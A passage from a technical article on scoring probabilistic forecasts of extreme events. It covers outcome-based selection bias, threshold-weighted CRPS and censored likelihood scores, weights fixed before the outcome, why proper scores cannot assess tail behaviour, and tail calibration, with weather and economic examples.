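| A forecast at least 20 mm | B can do nothing, but A can keep its forecasts below 20 mm and avoid any comparison |

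Under the second rule, suppose A forecasts 10 mm and B expects 16 mm. If B issues 16 mm, the agency ignores the case. If B issues 20 mm, the agency counts it, and B expects to win because 20 is closer to 16 than 10 is. If B expected 13 mm instead, it would do better to issue 13 mm and keep the case out of the comparison.

The safest selection rules use information that exists before the outcome and that no competitor controls, such as a holiday calendar or a third party's storm warning. An evaluator can then score the selected steps with any proper score, and honest reporting remains the best strategy at each one.

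### Economic forecasts and public blame

Lerch and colleagues found that selecting cases by outcome also changes model rankings in real data. They compared four models' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One was a single-variable autoregression with constant volatility, and another was a version whose coefficients and volatility could change over time. The table gives the CRPS of these two models' forecasts for the current quarter, over all quarters and over the roughly 10% with the lowest growth or the highest inflation.

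| Variable | Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, extreme quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Simple | 0.330 | 0.654 |
| Growth | Flexible | 0.292 | 0.659 |
| Inflation | Simple | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Inflation | Flexible | 0.143 | 0.236 |

The flexible model scored better over the full set of quarters for both variables, but the simple one scored better on the extreme quarters. One likely reason is that the models with constant volatility generally gave wider prediction intervals, and choosing quarters by their outcome favors wider intervals. Chance may also have contributed, since the selected sample has only about 11 quarters.

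On the extreme quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is harder to explain as a real difference in skill. The simple model's CRPS was 0.157 a year ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. Over all quarters, its CRPS was 0.187 a year ahead and 0.167 for the current quarter, as expected.

Public debate also judges forecasters by the extreme cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press praised economists who had predicted it for their superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

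Neither case alone shows whether the forecasts were good, because that depends on what the same people predicted when no crisis or earthquake followed. Lerch and colleagues cite Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's study of economic forecasters surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which those who did best on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the experts with the most media attention tended to make the least accurate predictions.

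### Users who care only about extremes

Errors on dry days matter even to an operator of flood defences, who has to decide whether to act before knowing which days will be extreme. Scoring only the extreme cases leaves out false alarms, and acting on a false alarm wastes resources.

Suppose that protecting against an outcome above 1.64 in the simulation costs 1 a day, and an unprotected extreme costs 10. Protecting then lowers the expected cost whenever the probability of an extreme is above 10%. The table shows the results for a user who follows each forecaster.

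| Forecaster followed | Days with protection | Extremes with protection in place | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 15% | 57% | 0.37 |
| Unconditional | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Extremist | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

The user who follows the extremist's forecasts looks best on the extreme days alone, because they had protection in place almost every time. Over the whole period, that user pays twice as much as someone who never protects, and nearly three times as much as the user who follows the perfect forecaster.

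Such users care about a decision at a high threshold, and that decision can go wrong on ordinary days too. Taggart therefore measures regret, which is the extra loss from acting on the forecast instead of perfect knowledge, and averages it over the thresholds that matter to the user. Proper scores that give more weight to high thresholds, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS, also include every case and penalise false alarms.

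Scoring only the extreme cases is legitimate when the question concerns only those cases. For example, an insurer may ask how large a flood would be if one occurred. By Gneiting's result, the best report for a forecaster scored only on actual floods is the distribution of flood sizes given a flood, which is what the insurer asked for. Those scores don't measure how well the forecaster predicts whether a flood will occur.

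Studies of single events can show why a model failed. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, consider such studies valuable but warn that they are prone to selection bias and may not generalise. Ranking models requires scoring ordinary cases as well. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, object to recent weather model comparisons that scored only the extremes that occurred.

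## How can critical time steps be given more weight fairly?

To emphasise critical time steps, an evaluator can either score every step and give more weight to the thresholds that matter, or choose or weight steps using only information available before the outcome. In both cases the weights don't depend on the outcome, so a proper score stays proper and doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts.

### Weighting thresholds

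The CRPS adds up Brier scores, one for each threshold $x$. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) multiplies each of them by a weight $w(x)$ that is never negative:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

Matheson and Winkler introduced the threshold-weighted CRPS in 1976, and Gneiting and Ranjan developed it in 2011 as an alternative to selecting cases by their outcomes. If the outcomes follow a distribution $G$, the expected score of a forecast $F$ exceeds that of $G$ by $\int w(x)\,(F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx$. This integral is never negative if the weights $w(x)$ are nonnegative, so the score is proper for any such weights.

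The simplest weight is 1 for thresholds at or above a cut-off $t$ and 0 below it. The twCRPS then equals the ordinary CRPS after clipping, which means replacing every value below $t$, in the forecast and in the outcome, by $t$ itself:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}\,|\max(X,t)-\max(y,t)| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\max(X,t)-\max(X',t)|.$$

Clipping doesn't move probability across any threshold above $t$, so the squared differences there stay the same. Below $t$, the cumulative distributions of the clipped forecast and the clipped outcome are both zero, so their difference is zero. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) proves a general version for any weight.

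The clipped form is convenient for ensembles because any program that calculates the CRPS can calculate the twCRPS from the clipped values. Suppose five members forecast maximum temperatures of 38, 39.5, 40.5, 41 and 42 °C, the cut-off is 40 °C and the outcome is 39 °C. Clipping raises the values below 40 to 40, so the members become 40, 40, 40.5, 41 and 42, and the outcome becomes 40. The average distance from the members to the outcome is 0.7 and half the average distance between members is 0.4, so the twCRPS is 0.3.

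### False alarms still count

The table compares two normal forecasts with a spread of 1, one with mean 41 and a cooler one with mean 38. The cut-off is again 40.

| Outcome | CRPS, mean 41 | twCRPS, mean 41 | CRPS, mean 38 | twCRPS, mean 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.44 | 0.60 | 7.44 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.0001 |
| 41 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.44 | 0.98 |
| 43 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 4.44 | 2.98 |

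The warmer forecast receives a penalty of 1.45 if the outcome is 43. For any outcome at or below 40, the penalty is 0.60, because the forecast gave an 84% probability to exceeding 40. The penalty is the same for all these outcomes because clipping turns them into 40. If the evaluator scored only the days above 40, this false alarm would receive no penalty.

The penalty limits how much a forecaster can gain by exaggerating. If every day's temperature is either 43 or below 40, always issuing the warmer forecast gives a better average twCRPS than always issuing the cooler one only if more than about 28% of days reach 43.

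In Lerch and colleagues' simulation of the forecaster's dilemma, the extremist, whose forecasts were always 2.5 too high, had the best CRPS on the top 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64. When the twCRPS with that threshold is calculated over all cases, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The extremist does much worse in ordinary cases. For example, when the predictable part of the outcome is zero and the outcome stays below 1.64, the extremist scores about 0.52 and the perfect forecaster about 0.0001.

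However, the perfect forecaster's lead over the unconditional one is small. Knowing the predictable part helps much less in forecasting the top 5% than in forecasting the whole distribution, where the CRPS is 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 0.57 for the unconditional one.

### Smooth weights

With a sharp cut-off, two forecasts that agree above $t$ get the same score however much they differ below it. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since a temperature of 39.9 °C harms people nearly as much as one of 40.1 °C. A smooth weight avoids both problems. A common choice is the cumulative distribution of a normal variable centred on the cut-off,

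$$w(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-t}{s}\right),$$

which rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a range set by $s$. Every threshold then has some weight, so the score is strictly proper.

The clipping formula still works if a smooth function $v$ replaces $\max(x,t)$. The function must rise at the rate $w(x)$, so that the distance between two values is the total weight between them. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for weighted scores, calls $v$ the chaining function. For the normal weight it is

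$$v(x) = (x-t)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-t}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-t}{s}\right).$$

With $t=40$ and $s=1$, the values 38, 40 and 42 become 0.01, 0.40 and 2.01. The gap between 38 and 40 shrinks from 2 to 0.39, while the gap between 40 and 42 shrinks only to 1.61. The log transform discussed earlier works the same way, with $v(x)=\log x$ and $w(x)=1/x$.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) lists similar weights for the lower tail, the centre and both tails at once. Both tails matter to a power company, for example, if frost and heat both raise demand.

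In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with a smooth weight centred on 1.64 and $s=1$, the perfect forecaster scores 0.053, the unconditional forecaster 0.062 and the extremist 0.673. The perfect forecaster's lead is clearer than with the sharp cut-off because the smooth weight includes more of the distribution.

### Conditional and censored likelihood

The log score has weighted versions too. Lerch and colleagues tested two that Diks and colleagues had proposed in 2011. With a sharp cut-off $t$, the *conditional likelihood score* is zero if the outcome is below $t$. Otherwise it is

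$$\mathrm{CL}(F,y) = -\log\frac{f(y)}{1-F(t)},$$

the log score of the forecast's distribution given that the outcome exceeds the threshold. The *censored likelihood score* is

$$\mathrm{CSL}(F,y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y \ge t,\\ -\log F(t) & \text{if } y < t.\end{cases}$$

It treats all outcomes below the threshold as a single event, "no extreme", and scores the probability that the forecast gave to that event.

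For the normal forecast with mean 41 and a cut-off of 40, an outcome of 43 gives a conditional score of 2.75 and a censored score of 2.92. The difference, 0.17, is $-\log 0.84$, the log score for forecasting an 84% probability of exceeding the cut-off. An outcome below 40 gives a conditional score of 0 and a censored score of 1.84.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues explain the censored score as the sum of a score for the size of the excess and a score for whether an exceedance occurs. A sum of proper scores is proper. The conditional score lacks the second part, so it gives the same value to a forecaster who expects extremes every day and one who expects them once a century, if both predict the same distribution of sizes.

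| Score | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.164 | 0.204 | 2.205 |

Like the twCRPS, both scores rank Lerch and colleagues' forecasters correctly. The conditional score penalises the extremist only for predicting extremes of the wrong size, and it gives the other two forecasters nearly the same score.

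The same split applies to the CRPS. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows how to restrict any proper score to values above the threshold by scoring the forecast's conditional distribution there. It also shows that adding a strictly proper score for whether the threshold is exceeded makes the result sensitive to the frequency of extremes as well as their sizes.

When no extreme occurs, the conditional CRPS plus a Brier score ignores how severe an event each forecast predicted. Suppose two forecasts each give a 10% probability to exceeding 40, one placing it at 41 and the other at 50, and the outcome is 35. The combined score is 0.01 for both, but the twCRPS is 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The conditional CRPS is also undefined for an ensemble with no members above the threshold, which is common when extremes are rare. For these reasons, Allen and colleagues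 recommend the twCRPS, or a closely related score that equals it for a sharp cut-off.

The twCRPS and the censored likelihood both censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, then apply an ordinary proper score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) states this principle for medical studies that end before every patient has had the event. For the log score, the evaluator can treat "below the threshold" as a single category. The CRPS needs distances, so the evaluator has to replace every value below the threshold with the threshold itself.

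### Choosing steps before the outcome

The other fair method is to select critical steps, or give them extra weight, using information that no competitor controls and that was available when the forecasts were made, such as a calendar, an official warning or a shared reference forecast.

Let $Z$ be that information and $a(Z)$ the weight, which is never negative and is the same for every competitor. Once $Z$ has a particular value $z$, the weight is a constant, so

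$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(Z)\,S(F,Y)\mid Z=z\big] = a(z)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(F,Y)\mid Z=z\big].$$

Multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which forecast has the lowest expected score. For every value of $z$, the best forecast is still the distribution the forecaster believes in given $z$, so it is also best on average over $z$.

Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule to make the same point in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*. If the chance of including a case depends only on $z$, the included cases have the same distribution of outcomes given $z$ as all cases. If the chance depends on the outcome, that distribution changes, and so does the best forecast.

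In the earlier example, demand is 300 on 5% of days and 100 on the rest. Suppose the weather service issues a cold warning on 10% of days, and demand peaks on 40% of those. The evaluator scores only the days with a warning. A forecaster who reports a 40% chance of a peak has an expected CRPS of 48, compared with 120 for one who always announces a peak and 80 for one who never does.

The warning must be available when forecasters make their forecasts. Suppose that in Lerch and colleagues' simulation, forecasts are due before anyone knows the predictable part $\mu$, so the honest forecast is always a standard normal distribution. An hour before each outcome, an agency learns $\mu$ and issues a warning if it is above 1. Outcomes after a warning average about 1.23, so scoring only those days again favours forecasts that are too high. Storm warnings issued on the day are therefore unsuitable for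 comparing forecasts made five days ahead, but they suit forecasts made later that day.

Selecting steps in this way measures how well forecasters do when there are signs of danger, including on many days when nothing happens. It leaves out events that arrive without any sign, so forecasters get no penalty for missing them. The twCRPS over all steps includes these events. An evaluator can also combine the two methods by calculating the twCRPS only on days with a warning.

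### A weight based on a reference forecast

The ENS-10 benchmark uses a weight of this kind. Ashkboos, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ENS-10*, released 20 years of ten-member ensemble forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre. The task is to correct the errors in the forecasts 48 hours ahead. Besides the CRPS, they report an "extreme event weighted" CRPS:

$$\mathrm{EECRPS} = |\mathrm{EFI}| \times \mathrm{CRPS}.$$

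The extreme forecast index (EFI) measures how far the ensemble departs from the usual weather for that place and time of year. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a magnitude above 0.8 counts as very unusual. Ashkboos and colleagues calculate it by comparing the ensemble's ten members with 1,620 earlier simulations, from nine dates around the same time of year in each of 18 years.

This score passes the test because the index is calculated from the original ensemble and past simulations, so its value is fixed before the outcome. Every correction method also gets the same weight at a given location and date. The original ensemble is one of the forecasts being compared, but this does no harm because its members are already fixed. If the index were calculated from new ensembles that ECMWF was entering in the comparison, ECMWF could reduce the weight of difficult cases by issuing forecasts closer to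 the usual weather.

The weighted score is fair, but it emphasises extremes only weakly. For temperature two metres above the ground, the best method, a transformer network, reduced the CRPS from the original ensemble's 0.733 to 0.626 and the weighted score from 0.250 to 0.214, an improvement of about 14.5% in both. The weighted score was about 34% of the CRPS for all six methods, so it added almost no information.

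One explanation is that the methods improved ordinary and unusual forecasts equally. But the weighting also favours unusual cases only mildly, since a very unusual case, with an index of 0.85, counts two and a half times as much as a typical one, with a weight of about 0.34. Setting the weight to 1 when the index is above 0.8 and to 0 below that would also keep the score proper, and would count only the unusual cases. Either choice would give little or no weight to an extreme that the ensemble failed to anticipate, because the index would be small.

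### Test sets that contain too many extremes

A proper weighted score cannot correct for a test set selected by outcome. Metzl and colleagues showed this with a generative neural network that forecasts rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead from satellite images. They scored it on two test sets of 122,644 sequences each, one drawn at random and one that heavily oversampled rainy sequences, as is common in the field.

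They varied guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the satellite images on the forecast. The twCRPS counts thresholds above 10 dBZ, where dBZ is a unit of radar reflectivity that indicates rain. The last column is the forecast frequency of intense rain (above 38 dBZ) divided by the observed frequency, on the random test set.

| Guidance | twCRPS, random test set | twCRPS, rainy test set | Frequency ratio, intense rain |
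|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.627 | 3.911 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 3.520 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 0.916 | 3.453 | 6.47 |

A developer using the rainy test set would choose the strongest guidance, which forecasts intense rain more than six times as often as it occurs. On the random test set, the weakest guidance does best on the same score.

The rainy set can still be used if the probability of including each sequence is known. Metzl and colleagues divided each score by that probability, so a dry sequence with a 1% chance of inclusion counts as 100 such sequences. With guidance at 1, the corrected twCRPS was 0.635, close to the 0.627 from the random set. The method fails if some cases had no chance of inclusion, as in a collection made up only of storms.

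### Who chooses the weight

Imperfect forecasts can rank differently under different weights, so the people who use the forecasts should choose the weight before seeing the scores. An evaluator who tries several thresholds can often find and report one at which a favoured model scores best.

Thresholds should come from past climate or from fixed limits, such as the capacity of a cable. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the test period, it depends on the outcomes being scored, and in a short test period one heatwave can move it. A threshold taken from the forecast, as in the tail score in *DeepLévy*, is worse because a forecaster can shift it by exaggerating the spread.

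The evaluator also has to decide how much more weight to give the tail. If the outcomes are standard normal and the forecast is correct, thresholds above the 95th percentile contribute only 3.6% of the expected CRPS. For them to contribute as much as all the others, they would need about 27 times the weight. Wessel and colleagues trained on the CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS, which is equivalent to a weight of 1 below the threshold and 21 above it.

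Ideally the weights reflect the harm done by wrong decisions. If a hospital's wrong decisions do five times as much harm above 40 °C as below it, the weight would be 5 above 40 °C and 1 below. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) observe in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* that researchers usually assume an expert will supply the weights, and propose learning them instead. A neural network adjusts the weights until the weighted score matches the costs or profits of the decisions that people would make with each forecast.

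The weighted score can match the decision cost exactly only if that cost can itself be written as a threshold-weighted score of the same type, with positive weights everywhere. Otherwise the match is approximate. The method also needs records of decisions and their costs, and the evaluator should learn the weight from past data and keep it fixed during the test.

### Rain forecasts scored both ways

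Evaluations should report the ordinary CRPS alongside any weighted score, because a weighting with a sharp cut-off ignores everything below it and because the two scores can rank models differently. Weighted scores can also make real differences between forecasts harder to detect. In some of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, significance tests based on the plain log score identified the correct forecast more often than tests based on weighted scores, even when the evaluator cared about the tail.

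Loveday and Hertneky reported both scores for two models of rainfall in the United States. GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind with grid cells about 25 km wide. The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) is a physics-based model with 3 km cells. The comparison covers 973 daily runs from January 2022 to August 2024, which forecast six-hour rainfall at automated weather stations up to 48 hours ahead. The threshold for each station was the 99th percentile of six-hour rainfall there from 1990 to 2020, according to a reconstruction of past weather.

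Both models issue a single value for each cell, so the CRPS for one cell is the absolute error. That puts detailed models at a disadvantage. Suppose the threshold is 30 mm, and 50 mm falls at station A but none at nearby station B. A detailed model that predicts 50 mm at B and none at A has a twCRPS of 20 at each station, 40 in total. A smooth model that predicts 15 mm at both has a total of 20, although it forecast no storm.

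Loveday and Hertneky therefore also treated all the cells around a station as an ensemble. If half of the detailed model's cells around each station have 50 mm and the other half have none, its twCRPS is 5 at each station. Its total of 10 is now better than the smooth model's. They compared areas of similar size, with 63 HRRR cells against one GraphCast cell, and 567 against nine.

| Comparison | CRPS | twCRPS above the 99th percentile |
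|---|---|---|
| One cell each | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at every lead time |
| Areas of similar size | HRRR better at every lead time | HRRR better only at short lead times |

The twCRPS shows that the HRRR's advantage in heavy rain is confined to the first hours, possibly because the model uses radar observations as a starting point. The CRPS for similar areas, used alone, would favour the HRRR for every purpose. With the threshold raised to the 99.9th percentile, the HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead, and only for the larger area. GraphCast forecast large amounts much less often than they occurred, so its better scores did not come from predicting heavy rain well. It was also the only AI model with a long enough archive of six-hour rainfall forecasts when the analysis began, so the result provides little evidence about newer ones.

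Loveday and Hertneky also plotted the average Brier score at each rainfall threshold. If one model has the better Brier score at every threshold, it has the better twCRPS under any weight, so the choice of weight can change the ranking only if the curves cross. They often did. Six hours ahead, the HRRR was better at thresholds below about 5 mm for every size of area, but at higher thresholds, which model was better depended on the size of the area. The CRPS came mostly from small amounts of rain because they are much more common.

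## What can a good score for the tail still hide?

A forecast can be badly wrong about the rarest events and still have almost the best possible expected score, even on the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS). No proper score avoids this, however it weights the tail. Directly checking calibration in the tail can reveal such errors, but an accurate check requires hundreds of extreme events.

### Nearly the best score with the wrong tail

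Two distributions are *tail equivalent* if they have the same upper limit and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding a threshold approaches a positive constant as the threshold rises towards that limit. If the ratio approaches zero or infinity, one distribution has a heavier tail than the other. A Student-t distribution, for example, has a heavier tail than any normal distribution.

Taillardat and colleagues proved that, for any distribution of outcomes, a forecast that is not tail equivalent to it can have an expected twCRPS arbitrarily close to the best possible. For example, suppose that outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a forecaster issues a mixture with 99% of its weight on this distribution and 1% on a heavy-tailed one, whose probability of exceeding $x$ is $(1+x/2)^{-2}$.

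| Threshold | Exceedance probability, exponential | Exceedance probability, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 134 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 12,100 |

The expected CRPS of the mixture exceeds the best possible value, 0.5, by only 0.000006. This excess depends on squared gaps between the cumulative distributions, and giving a component a weight of 1% shrinks its squared gap by a factor of 10,000. The mixture overstates the chance of exceeding 10 by a factor of seven, yet its expected twCRPS for thresholds above 10 is only 0.7% above the best possible.

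The excess stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped. A forecaster who issues the exponential distribution when outcomes follow the mixture therefore also loses only 0.000006, even though this forecast gives a probability of 1 in 485 million to an event that happens once in 12,100 cases.

### Why every proper score has this weakness

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extended the result to all proper scores with finite expected values. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $H$ any distribution with a heavier tail, and $F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)G + \lambda H$ their mixture. Let $\bar S(F,G)$ be the expected score of a forecast $F$ when outcomes follow $G$.

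If outcomes followed the mixture, a share $1-\lambda$ of them would come from $G$ and the rest from $H$. The mixture would then be the best forecast, so it would score at least as well as $G$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar S(F_\lambda,G) + \lambda\,\bar S(F_\lambda,H) \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,\bar S(G,G) + \lambda\,\bar S(G,H).$$

Propriety also means that $\bar S(F_\lambda,H)$ is at least $\bar S(H,H)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

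$$0 \;\le\; \bar S(F_\lambda,G) - \bar S(G,G) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\big].$$

The bracket does not depend on $\lambda$, so the excess goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. But the mixture has a heavier tail than $G$ for any $\lambda$ above zero. The proof assumes only that the score is proper, so it also applies to proper scores that put more weight on the tail.

With unlimited data, a strictly proper score still ranks the true forecast above the other one, but no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every wrong tail. This matters little to a power company that plans for the highest 5% of demand, because it has plenty of data at its threshold. But an engineer who designs a dam for a flood expected once in 10,000 years has to rely on the part of the forecast that scores hardly test.

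Using many scores at once does not solve the problem either. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) considered collections of proper scores in which at least one score always separates the truth from a heavier-tailed forecast by some minimum amount. They proved that when the truth has the heavier tail, the largest score difference between forecast and truth in such a collection is infinite, however slightly the tails differ. The collection could therefore show that a tail is wrong, but not which of two wrong tails is better.

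Scoring a single number that describes the tail, such as the *tail index* $\gamma$ of a heavy-tailed distribution, fails too. Exceedance probabilities for such a distribution fall roughly as $x^{-1/\gamma}$. Suppose distribution A has an index of 0.2 and distribution B an index of 0.5. Any mixture of them has an index of 0.5, because B's heavier tail dominates at large $x$. If an error measure always gave the correct index the lowest expected error, a report of 0.2 would have the lower expected error for outcomes from A, and a report of 0.5 for outcomes from B. Expected errors change linearly with B's share of the mixture, so the two reports would tie at some share in between. But 0.5 is the correct index for that mixture and should have the lower expected error, so no such error measure can exist.

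The variance has no consistent error measure of its own either, but a forecaster can calculate it from the mean and the mean of the squares, which both have one. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under mild conditions, the tail index cannot be calculated from any finite list of summaries that have consistent error measures. They point out that high quantiles are easier to evaluate, since the pinball loss is consistent at any level, and that the index is often used only to estimate those quantiles.

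### Opposite errors with the same CRPS

A forecast whose tail is much too light can also get the same CRPS as one whose tail is much too heavy. Taillardat and colleagues show this with generalised Pareto distributions, the standard model in extreme value theory for how far outcomes exceed a high threshold. The probability of an excess larger than $x$ is $(1+\gamma x/\sigma)^{-1/\gamma}$, where $\sigma$ is the scale and $\gamma$ is the shape, or tail index.

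Suppose the outcomes have a scale of 1 and a shape of $\gamma$, and the forecaster multiplies both by a factor $a$. The expected CRPS is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + 2a\left[\frac{1}{2(2-a\gamma)} - \frac{1}{1+a-a\gamma}\right].$$

The table uses this formula with a shape of 0.1. The third column gives the level that an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding under the forecast.

| Factor $a$ | Forecast | 1-in-1,000 level | Expected CRPS |
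|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halved | 4.1 | 0.678 |
| 1 | Correct | 10.0 | 0.585 |
| 1.63 | Too heavy | 20.9 | 0.678 |
| 2 | Doubled | 29.8 | 0.794 |

By Taillardat and colleagues' own formula, the doubled forecast has more than twice the excess CRPS of the halved one, in line with the general tendency of the CRPS to favour narrow forecasts. They are therefore wrong to write that, because both forecasts score about 0.7, the CRPS cannot separate them.

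Their broader point still holds, because the halved forecast gets the same score as one whose scale and shape are 1.63 times too large. The halved forecast puts the 1-in-1,000 level at less than half its true value, while the other puts it at more than double. Even a forecast that is certain the outcome will be zero gets the same score as one whose scale and shape are about 2.7 times too large.

### Rankings that change with the threshold

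Raising the threshold of the twCRPS can reverse a ranking. In another example from Taillardat and colleagues, each outcome follows an exponential distribution whose rate changes from day to day, with an average of 1. The ideal forecaster knows the rate. The climatological forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, a generalised Pareto with a scale of 1 and a shape of 0.25. The extremist knows the rate but issues an exponential distribution with a mean 1.5 times too high. These are their expected scores:

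| Forecaster | CRPS | twCRPS, top 12.5% | twCRPS, top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.667 | 0.230 | 0.0736 |
| Climatological | 0.762 | 0.265 | 0.0829 |
| Extremist | 0.733 | 0.260 | 0.0836 |

The extremist scores better than the climatological forecaster on the CRPS and on the twCRPS for the top 12.5% of outcomes, but worse on the twCRPS once the threshold passes about the 96% quantile.

Differences this small are also hard to confirm. On 100,000 simulated cases, the Diebold–Mariano statistic for this pair was 9.9 in the extremist's favour at the lower threshold and 2.6 in the climatological forecaster's favour at the higher one. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, so 1,000 cases would typically give about 1.0 and 0.3, neither of which is significant.

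### Weighted scores and the power of tests

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Lerch and colleagues found little evidence that a weighted score gives a test more power when two forecasts differ in the tail.

Lerch and colleagues first repeated a simulation by Diks and colleagues in which the outcomes are standard normal. One forecast is correct and the other is a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. The weighted scores count only outcomes below a threshold, and their power appeared to grow as the threshold moved further into the tail. But the sample grew as well, from about 220 observations at a threshold of −2 to 3,700 at −3, because the design always kept five expected observations below the threshold. On the same samples, the plain log score was competitive in two-sided tests and had much higher power than the weighted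 scores in one-sided tests at far thresholds.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, explains why. To choose between two fully specified distributions with densities $f_0$ and $f_1$, the most powerful test at a given false alarm rate uses the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the data. For independent outcomes, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$\sum_t \log\frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)} = \sum_t \big[\mathrm{LogS}(F_0,y_t) - \mathrm{LogS}(F_1,y_t)\big],$$

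which is the difference between the total log scores. A Diebold–Mariano test on the log score uses the same sum, with a critical value estimated from the data. A weighted score discards part of the evidence, including outcomes in the centre, where the normal and Student-t densities also differ.

The lemma applies only if one of the two forecasts is true, which is rare in practice. Lerch and colleagues therefore compared two wrong forecasts, using 100 observations and three distributions that differ only above zero: the standard normal, a distribution with the upper tail of a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, and an equal mixture of the two. Whichever of the first two is true, the mixture is a better forecast than the other under any proper score.

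When the truth was normal, the twCRPS and the censored likelihood favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the truth was heavy-tailed, they favored the mixture over the normal forecast less often as the threshold rose, and favored the normal forecast more often. The plain CRPS also detected the better forecast more often than the plain log score when the truth was heavy-tailed, so the log score is not always the most powerful choice.

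The cause is that a high threshold often lies above all the data. The twCRPS of every case is then

$$\int_t^\infty \big(1-F(x)\big)^2\,dx,$$

which does not depend on the outcome and is always lower for the forecast with the lighter tail. With a threshold of 5, about 69% of samples of 100 from the heavy-tailed distribution contain no exceedance, and in all of them the normal forecast wins. The conditional likelihood score is zero for every forecast in such samples, so it cannot separate them at all.

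Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores bring "rather limited" gains in statistical power. In their comparison of US economic forecasts, the twCRPS ranked the models much as the CRPS did, but usually with weaker statistical evidence. Weighted scores are still useful for measuring performance on the outcomes that matter to a user, but they do not add information when data are scarce.

### Tail calibration

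An evaluator can check whether the forecast probabilities of extremes are right, rather than rank forecasts. Allen and colleagues split this check into two parts, one for how often extremes occur and one for how large they are.

For a threshold $t$ and forecasts $F_1,\dots,F_n$, the *occurrence ratio* is the number of outcomes above the threshold divided by the number the forecasts predicted:

$$\frac{\text{number of } y_i > t}{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(1-F_i(t)\big)}.$$

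If 1,000 forecasts predicted 20 exceedances in total and 30 occurred, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts understated the risk.

To check the sizes, the evaluator calculates the following value for every outcome above the threshold:

$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}.$$

The forecast sizes of extremes can be checked by calculating, for each outcome above a threshold, the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller value, given that the threshold was exceeded. If a forecast gives a 2% chance to temperatures above 40 °C and a 0.5% chance to temperatures above 42 °C, an outcome of 42 °C has a value of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the forecast sizes are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, extremes are larger than the forecasts allowed for.

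A forecast has *tail calibration* in the basic sense if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values approach an even spread as the threshold rises towards the upper limit of the outcomes. Any real check has to use a finite threshold, so Wessel and colleagues instead require both conditions to hold at a chosen threshold.

A forecast can get the sizes of exceedances right but not their number, or the reverse. A forecaster who doubles every correct exceedance probability in the tail gets the sizes right, but has an occurrence ratio of 0.5. Now suppose the rate of an exponential outcome varies from day to day, and the forecaster draws a rate each day from the same long-run distribution, independently of the true rate. The predicted number of exceedances is right on average, but the forecast understates their size, because they tend to occur on days when the true rate is low and outcomes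 are large, and the forecaster doesn't know which days those are.

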